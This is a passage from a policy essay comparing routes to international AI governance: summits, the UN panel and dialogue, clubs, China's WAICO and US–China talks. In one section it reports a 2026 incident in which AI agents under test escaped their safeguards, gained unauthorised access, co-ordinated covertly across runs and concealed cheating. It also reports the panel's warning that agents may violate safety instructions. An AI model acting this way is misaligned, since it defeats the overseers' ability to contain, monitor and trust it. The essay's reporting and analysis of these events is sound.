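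China signed the declaration in Paris, and its vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, said his country was willing to work with others on development and security. Some of the people most worried about AI were disappointed with the summit. Amodei called it a "missed opportunity", according to Observer, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made the same criticism.

At the New Delhi summit, the United States and China both endorsed a declaration that dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI. The text was voluntary and committed either government to little, so the two signatures are weaker evidence of co-operation than those at Bletchley. They do show that the United States, after refusing to sign in Paris, was still willing to endorse a joint declaration.

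Military AI has its own summit series, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in The Hague in February 2023. More than sixty states, including the United States and China, endorsed its first call to action. A similar number, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024. Support fell at the third meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final document. They included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

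### What outlived the meetings

Defenders of summits can point to two products that continued after the meetings ended. One is the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, and Bengio leads the roughly one hundred experts who write it. Later summits have served as its deadlines, with an interim version published before Seoul, the first full edition in January 2025 before Paris, and the second in February 2026 before New Delhi.

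The report seems to have had some influence on how officials and experts talk about risk. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) summarises a private discussion in July 2026 whose participants saw views of AI risk converging across international meetings. The participants partly credited this report and one from the UN's scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs. Both reports found gaps in how risks are measured and reduced before AI systems are released.

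The other product is a network of national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the time of Bletchley. Canada and Britain later agreed that their institutes would work together, which ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* describes as building on the Bletchley Declaration. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members included Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, but not China.

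The network still exists, but in December 2025 it dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's institute is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

CAISI announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Tanner and colleagues, and already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its position in Washington is less secure than its ties to developers. A June 2026 executive order set up a separate voluntary scheme under which developers can give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. President Trump put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of it and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues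 could not tell whether the scheme would connect to CAISI's testing.

The summits left working institutions behind, and their technical staff can compare test methods whatever theme the next host chooses. But each institute depends on its own government for money and authority, and a summit communiqué cannot protect it if that government changes its policy.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

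Macron's meeting on 9 November 2026 is the most recent test of the same method, though it was not one of the main summits. The French presidency calls the resulting text the "Paris Call". The Dutch foreign ministry published it, with a list of signatories, as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026).

Governments, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want it to focus especially on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If they do, outsiders could compare results that companies now present in their own ways.

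Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise is one of the firmer commitments in the text, and it matters because a model can cause harm before its release. The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with their existing arrangements. Companies that already admit evaluators may not have to change anything, and others could argue that outside testing is not appropriate or proportionate in their case.

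The section on incident warnings is similarly mixed. Its opening sentence commits all signatories to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but in the detailed passage they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents and losses of control, and of exploring whether a co-operation mechanism would help. Macron said afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on better sharing of alerts, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The signatories did commit to that general aim, but none promised to tell a particular government about a particular kind of incident within a set number of days, as governments would in the forum reconstructed above.

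Governments made one fairly definite promise of their own, to offer secure, confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. But they only recognised that their laws need to be clear about legal responsibility for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

According to the Dutch list, the heads of state or government of nine countries signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies on the list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Canada's initial list, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), left out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but included a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil-society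 groups.

The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, but the declaration remains open to them. Leaders from Google DeepMind and Meta had attended the lunch at Évian. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the November meeting only weeks after Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Attending a summit requires little, so a reluctant government can listen without committing itself. The European Union had no official representative on the list of participants, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, which is odd for a meeting in Paris about common rules.

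### Does anyone check the last communiqué?

The main complaint about summits is that each host resets the agenda and nobody checks whether earlier promises were kept. Csernatoni thinks that summits should lead to binding agreements, but that they often produce symbolic ones. The Change.org petition *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again* traces a drift away from safety in the names of the events, which went from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact".

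Critics have plenty of evidence to cite. The reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's earlier scheme for AI developers, was updated in May 2026 as the group's digital ministers met. The leaders' texts at Évian a month later did not mention the process, according to Tanner and colleagues. The November declaration cites Hiroshima and the Seoul commitments as foundations, but leaves out Bletchley, New Delhi and even France's own summit of February 2025. It also sets no deadlines or review date. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the content, but that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work."

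Defenders reasonably answer the first half of the complaint by pointing out that a host that can reset the agenda can also correct it. France moved the series towards investment in early 2025, then called a meeting about safety after a year in which AI agents had broken into real computer systems. Britain, which had refused to sign the first Paris text, signed the second. Neither change required anyone to amend a mandate by consensus.

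Supporters of summits can also argue that no stricter agreement was available. France spent September and October 2026 trying to set up a high-level G7 group to test advanced models and share information on incidents. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the French Senate that the United States would not join the other six in a statement and wanted to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), citing Politico Europe. An American official called the proposal vague and worried about bureaucracy. If the United States would not accept a working group among allies, it was unlikely to accept binding rules that month, whereas voluntary declarations let willing governments start without it.

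This argument does not address the second half of the complaint. A government can make a voluntary promise and still report on it a year later, as the CSCE's members did. The next host could open the meeting by asking each signatory what it had done since the last one, which would require neither a treaty nor a permanent secretariat. The Geneva summit and Britain's presidency of the G20, both in 2027, will be chances to try this. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to put AI high on the G20's agenda, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

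## The case for the United Nations

By late November 2026, 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, according to a message from Macron reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. In July, 163 countries had sent delegations to Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new yearly meeting of the United Nations (UN). A summit host chooses which governments to invite. The founders of a Helsinki-style forum would also have to choose about forty governments and leave out the rest, whereas the UN's 193 members already have seats.

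Those seats matter most to governments without a frontier developer. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Geneva meeting, said in an interview carried by allAfrica that most such developers are in the United States and China, and that developing countries worry they will fall too far behind to catch up. These countries have little to offer a coalition that picks its members by capability, but an AI system that gets out of control could still damage their computers. They are also badly prepared for that. High-income countries have about 500 AI incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to UN figures in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

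The UN also already has rules of procedure, official languages and a formula for sharing costs, which cover most of what the ambassadors at Dipoli spent over half a year working on. Its members want to discuss AI. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, up from three in 2017.

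There is also a historical argument. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, recalls that governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944 and replaced a patchwork of national rules with a single framework, which helped to make flying much safer. The Soviet Union did not join until 1970, so a UN agency can evidently do useful work for decades without one of the great powers. But a country can refuse to let an unsafe aircraft land, whereas it has less control over an AI model that runs on servers abroad. One way to gain more control, which Macron has suggested, is to make acceptance of the Paris principles a condition of market access.

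### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's two AI bodies come from the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In the Compact, member states decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and to start the Global Dialogue. The General Assembly set out their detailed terms in a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

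The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. The UN Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. More than 2,600 people were candidates for the first Panel, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and UN employees cannot serve.

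No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The United States and China can therefore have at most four of the 40 seats between them, although they have most of the frontier developers. This makes it hard for either country to dominate the Panel, but it also deprives the Panel of some inside knowledge. The members can partly make up for that by consulting outside experts informally.

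The Panel writes one summary report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and can add briefs on particular subjects. The reports have to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe what a safeguard does but should not tell governments to adopt it. It analyses existing research and has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's records. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, can update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

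UN officials do not review or approve the AI panel's findings. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Without that step, the AI panel can be quicker and blunter, but its findings are easier to ignore because no government has endorsed them.

The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside another UN event. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups discuss international co-operation and exchange best practices, but do not negotiate commitments. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

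The Assembly limited both bodies to non-military AI and gave them no budget of their own. It asked the Secretary-General to staff them from existing resources and asked donors for voluntary contributions.

### What the two bodies have produced

The Panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before the Geneva meeting. Its main warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also described a dilemma for policymakers, who need scientific evidence to govern AI well but may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

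More than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers, came to Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The organisers had received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions they need. Most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

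The co-chairs' summary reflects the governments' preference. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI, so investment and co-operation are essential.
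- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

No government would probably object to any of this. None of the four areas concerns how to test frontier models or what to do if one escapes control. Even organisations that share the emphasis on development wanted more. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress.

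The Panel's first brief, published on 21 September 2026, was much more specific. It dealt with that summer's attack on Hugging Face by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI had been testing. The agents got around the test's safeguards and gained unauthorised internet and administrator access, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). They co-ordinated across supposedly separate runs through an internal software tool not designed for communication, and concealed attempts to cheat.

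Bengio said that researchers had long feared a combination of three things: an AI system with a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that let it do so. He thought all three had now come together outside a laboratory. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The immediate lesson was about basic cybersecurity practices, which OpenAI had overlooked. The Panel's graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and knowingly violate safety instructions. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

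The Panel's assessment is probably the best evidence so far for the UN route. Experts from every region assessed a dangerous incident within the same season and published the result for any government to read. But because the Panel only analyses existing evidence, it depends on what developers and outside investigators disclose. A government that wanted to know more would have to ask the United States or OpenAI directly.

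On 23 November 2026 the UN's Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the government of Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The hosts wanted shared principles and methods that states could adapt to their own systems, rather than a treaty or binding rules. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI processors. The UN already supports a network of 27 centres for building AI capacity, and Guterres has proposed a global fund for the same purpose, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

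Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take up the framework. He also said in Bridgetown that power is moving from states to a small number of companies and people, and that institutions from the 1940s, including the UN, are "not adequately equipped" for that.

### The call for a new institution

The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, want UN members to consider going further. They launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September 2026, the day of the Panel's brief. Stubb's office counted 22 signatories from 20 countries in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). There are more signatories than countries because Finland's prime minister signed as well as its president, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. Some reports, including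 dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, mistakenly say 22 countries signed. The list extends beyond Europe to Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but does not include the United States or China.

The leaders asked companies to have transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. They asked governments to co-ordinate standards and report serious incidents to one another. They asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

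The last of these powers is the most original. For example, the institution might set a threshold at the ability to break into well-defended computers without human help. If evaluators found that a new model could do this, the institution would convene governments while the developer was still withholding the model. A Helsinki-style forum, by contrast, would meet on a date fixed long in advance, whatever models could do by then. The threshold would work only if evaluators had good access and reported what they found, so the request to governments depends on the request to companies. The leaders did not specify who would choose the thresholds or what governments could do at the meeting besides talk.

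The call's wording is cautious in other ways. It asked states to "explore" an institution that would "enable" verification, which might mean helping others to check instead of sending its own inspectors. Stubb himself reportedly prefers a more ambitious option, a UN body like the IAEA, although the call does not mention that agency.

An agency modelled on the IAEA would be far stronger than anything the UN now has for AI. The IAEA's inspectors visit nuclear sites under agreements with each state and account for the material they find. Its board can report a state to the Security Council by majority vote, so the accused government cannot block the decision on its own, as it could in the CSCE. AI would be harder to inspect. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but a developer can copy a model or make it more capable with further training in the same building. Counting the chips in a data centre would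 give inspectors only a rough idea of what the models running on them could do. Both nuclear superpowers also belonged to the IAEA from the start. An AI agency without the United States and China could still help its members test imported models, but it would have no access to most of the laboratories that make them.

The initiative has continued to attract governments. Leaders from 31 countries took part in an online follow-up meeting, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) dates the meeting to 28 October. Experts from interested states are now due to discuss possible international mechanisms.

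### How the Dialogue compares with a Helsinki-style forum

The comparison below uses the forum reconstructed earlier, with its illustrative numbers.

| Feature | UN Global Dialogue | Reconstructed Helsinki-style forum |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Open to all 193 UN members, with companies, academics and civil society taking part | About forty governments, with company engineers as advisers |
| Decision rule | No joint decisions at the yearly meeting; the co-chairs write the summary | Consensus, so any government can block a text |
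| Agenda | Seven listed subjects, including safety, capacity and human rights, but no military AI | Three baskets, on security, benefits and rights |
| Review | The General Assembly can reconsider the mandate in its 2027–28 session | Each government reports on its own conduct after a year |

The Dialogue already does some of what the forum would do. It offers equal seats and a fixed schedule of meetings, and it covers much the same subjects. In Geneva the organisers grouped these into four themes that look a lot like the Helsinki baskets: AI's wider implications, the gap between countries, safety, and human rights. The Panel also provides a shared account of the facts, which the CSCE never had. A new forum that started its own scientific panel, or its own programme for training evaluators in poor countries, would mostly duplicate the UN's work.

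The resemblance to baskets is limited, however. In the CSCE, a government could make a concession in one basket in return for something in another. Delegates at the Dialogue state their views and have nothing to trade. Nobody asks a government the following year whether it reported an incident or shared its tests. Two days a year would also be far too short for the kind of drafting the CSCE's diplomats did in Geneva. The military exclusion removes another large part of what the CSCE did. If a defence ministry's AI system broke into a neighbour's network, neither the Panel nor the Dialogue could take up the case.

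Other parts of the UN could fill some of these gaps. The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority over a great power's objection, which a consensus forum could never do, although the outvoted state would not have to obey it. The Security Council can deal with military matters and issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them. The Council discussed AI in September 2026, and a former OECD official complains in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* that many members warned against intruding on the work of other UN agencies. She thinks governments can create a body quickly when they want one, and cites the International Energy Agency, the Financial Action Task Force on money laundering, and a recent framework on corporate tax. These are good examples of speed, but governments set up all three through the G7 or the OECD, a club of mostly rich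 countries, not the UN.

The UN could also make better use of the Dialogue. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) proposed a roadmap that would set priorities and sequence the yearly meetings. The resolution contains the beginnings of one. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Unlike their predecessors, they must hold consultations among governments to "agree on common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

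Those consultations are the closest thing in the UN's plans to the talks at Dipoli. If governments could agree on a list of questions for later negotiation, the review would be a good time to give the Dialogue a mandate to negotiate. The Assembly created the Dialogue without a vote, and could change it the same way only if the United States, which rejects UN authority over AI, did not object.

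## The case for small coalitions and direct US–China talks

Only a few of the 193 governments that can discuss AI at the UN could stop a company from training a frontier model. Supporters of small coalitions think those few should settle the main questions first and let others join afterwards. They would probably consider even the reconstructed Helsinki-style forum, with its forty seats, too large.

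The case usually starts with computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) examined 500 large AI computing systems and found about 75 per cent of their total performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The figures date from March 2025 and cover perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but only a very large error would change the ranking. After visiting Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, President Trump said that other nations were in the race "but mostly it is the two of us", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That week, analysts at CICIR, a foreign-policy think tank in Beijing, argued that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead other countries to an effective framework, according to the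 newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a small group will often provide a shared benefit when a large group would not, because each member receives enough of it to justify the cost. Suppose a safeguard would spare the world damage worth 100 and costs the country that adopts it 10. A country that would suffer a fifth of the damage gains 20, so it should adopt the safeguard whatever others do. A country that would suffer a fiftieth gains only 2 and will wait for another country to adopt it. For accidents, the United States and China may be in the first position because their economies are huge and networked. But if adopting the safeguard also means falling behind a rival, the cost could be far more than 10, and then neither will adopt it alone.

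Small meetings make it easier to discuss secrets. An official who explains how a model evaded its safety tests is also describing a weakness that an attacker could use, and few officials would do that in front of forty delegations. This is a good reason for allies to meet privately, but privacy helps much less in talks between Washington and Beijing, because each keeps its secrets mainly from the other.

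Two rivals can also grant each other equal inspection rights. The 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each country send inspectors to the other's missile sites. The treaties that limited the superpowers' nuclear arsenals all came from direct talks between Washington and Moscow, while the CSCE dealt with troops and manoeuvres. Anyone who mainly wants limits on the most dangerous systems can reasonably count this against the Helsinki model, but the two processes ran side by side, so it is not a reason to choose only one.

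### Clubs of like-minded states

A club is a coalition that chooses its own members. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process is the best-known example for frontier AI. G7 leaders launched it in May 2023 and by the end of October had published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Companies that follow the code test their systems before and after release, protect them from theft, and report on what they can and cannot do. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework in which companies describe how they apply the code. About twenty organisations filed reports in the first round.

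The G7 governments, which broadly trusted each other, produced a code in less than six months, whereas the CSCE's negotiators needed 22 months in Geneva. The G7 also added supporters of the process without reopening the text. About fifty countries now belong to its "Friends Group", although most of them had no part in writing the code.

China has no part in it, though, and companies write their own reports. The G7's members do not always agree either. The United States refused to join France's proposed group on testing and incidents in the autumn of 2026. A small membership removes some obstacles, but it does not ensure agreement on how much regulation AI needs. At Évian in June there was talk of a US-led coalition to shape AI rules. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), says that such a project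 should stay separate from talks with China, if it goes ahead at all.

A club can also be large. The Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD hosts, has 46 member countries and the European Union, more participants than the CSCE had in 1975. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, they take part on an equal footing. But a country can join only by consensus of the existing members, whereas every European state had a right to attend at Helsinki. The members include the United States and India but not China.

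### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that is based in Shanghai and follows the purposes of the UN Charter (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026).

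The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). None was from the G7 or the European Union, as The Business Times notes in *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. Eight more signed at the end of July, named in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. The total has since reached 38, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026).

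WAICO is meant to help its members exchange technology, align their national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and use AI in industry and medicine. This is attractive to a government without a frontier AI developer. At the members' first summit, held in Beijing in November, an Iranian delegate asked for all countries to have affordable access to computing power and models. The delegate also warned that "unilateral coercive measures" widen the gap between countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. The Iranians proposed a WAICO department for AI ethics and condemned the United States and Israel for using military AI.

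It is less clear how WAICO will make decisions. The Chinese foreign ministry's announcement of the signing names "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" as the guiding vision, a principle that doesn't specify how members will vote. China seems likely to have the most influence whatever the voting rule, because it hosts the headquarters, keeps the official copy of the treaty, and was the first to ratify it. A foreign ministry spokesman said China would also look after the organisation's operations in the meantime, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026).

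The small-numbers argument does not fit WAICO very well. It has 38 signatories, about as many as the CSCE had members, but only one of them comes close to the United States in frontier AI. Even if they all agreed to limit training, American companies would carry on as before. WAICO is better placed to influence how AI spreads. If Chinese companies supply the models and Chinese institutes train the officials, many members may adopt Chinese technical standards without being ordered to.

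### US–China talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China, the two governments with most of the computing power, held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They did not issue a joint statement or agree on any project. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about export controls on advanced chips. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between the delegations. Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the conversation drifted towards politics and trade.

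One result came at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima in November 2024, where Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said so together. Their governments then held no more formal talks on AI risk for almost two years.

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and withheld the model from the public. Trump visited Beijing the following month, and on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought it could begin within four to eight weeks, but it took about four months. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the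 first session had just taken place during a round of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Late on 25 September, in the week of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious incidents, and would hold the next meeting by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. China's foreign ministry announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and also expected another exchange in November.

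Whether that exchange took place depends on what counts as one. By 17 November the two governments had not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met two days later in Shenzhen, around another APEC summit. Bessent had said beforehand that this meeting would advance the dialogue, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). But neither side appears to have publicised a working session of officials and experts, which is what most people would call a dialogue.

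Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024, but the evidence for it is weaker. The agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Chinese state media gave a more general account of what Xi had said (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The table compares how the two sides have described the track so far.

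| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | Bessent: a protocol on best practices, to keep powerful models away from non-state actors | Foreign ministry: two major AI powers should promote AI's development and governance together |
| First session, September | Bessent worked on an incident channel in meetings before the summit | Commerce ministry: an AI dialogue within the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultation |
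| Plans for November | Bessent: test models before release and keep human judgment in command | Foreign ministry: discuss the technology's risks and benefits |
| Shenzhen, November | Bessent: humans involved in all military decisions, and no autonomy for major military actions | Xinhua: prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

Some of these differences are only about emphasis, but the last one could matter in a crisis, because a Chinese officer has no published text that repeats what Bessent told CNBC. Even his version is vague, since a human who spends ten seconds approving a machine's list of targets is "involved." Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

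The incident channel has a similar gap, because neither government has said publicly who will staff it, what counts as a serious incident, or what the other side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The CSCE's military measures avoided this problem by setting a numerical threshold. In 1975, they required notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops, so nobody had to judge whether an exercise was serious.

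Even so, the bilateral track has moved quickly by diplomatic standards. Trump and Xi met three times in about six months and may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. But the track depends heavily on two men and on a timetable set for trade talks. Officials who meet to discuss tariffs can easily come to treat an AI safeguard as something else to exchange for a concession.

### How much two rivals could promise each other

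MacCarthy and Schonander propose regular meetings where technical experts from government agencies would share research and methods without bargaining. The subjects would initially be limited to cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. Experts could compare how they test models before release and keep them within safe environments. The agenda would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to give up open-source models.

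They borrow the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment to describe safeguards that each government would adopt because it considered them sensible, whatever the other did. Their model is the 2024 nuclear statement. Both leaders already wanted humans to control nuclear weapons, so neither gave anything up, and they had to negotiate only when and where to say so.

Other analysts would go further. Paul Triolo hopes for a mechanism to manage crises, with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and the theft of models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some limits on Chinese development and modest limits on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are too ambitious for the next phase, though they accept that red lines might follow a period of confidence-building.

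The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that has long warned of human extinction from AI, has the most ambitious plan. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Superintelligence here means an AI system far more capable than people at nearly everything, and the treaty would halt work towards it until that work could proceed safely. Its main provisions fit together as follows:

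- Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations and would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.
- Owners of more than about 16 advanced AI chips (measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100) would have to keep them in facilities that the coalition could monitor.
- Members would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to check.
- Other states could join and accept the same terms.

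The treaty's ceiling is very low. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and the ceiling is about a twentieth of that. People could keep using existing models. The chip rule makes the ceiling enforceable, because a large run needs thousands of chips and only a few companies can make them. The treaty includes the research ban because the ceiling would limit AI less as researchers learn to get more from each calculation.

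The draft concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Trump said in May that it was "a little hard" to put guardrails in place while the two countries were competing. A chip register would also need help from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which are essential to the supply chain, so a treaty between two powers would soon have to include several more countries.

MacCarthy and Schonander's plan is far more likely to happen, but it works only for safeguards that each country would want even if the other did nothing, which probably include better tests for dangerous biological knowledge. A government that fears losing the race will pause training only if its rival does too, and it will want proof. Parallel action cannot provide that proof, so anyone who thinks the main danger comes from the race itself needs a negotiated bargain at some point, though not necessarily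 MIRI's. An expert exchange could still prepare for one, since inspectors would need agreed tests and definitions before they could check anything.

### Outsiders and the offer of access

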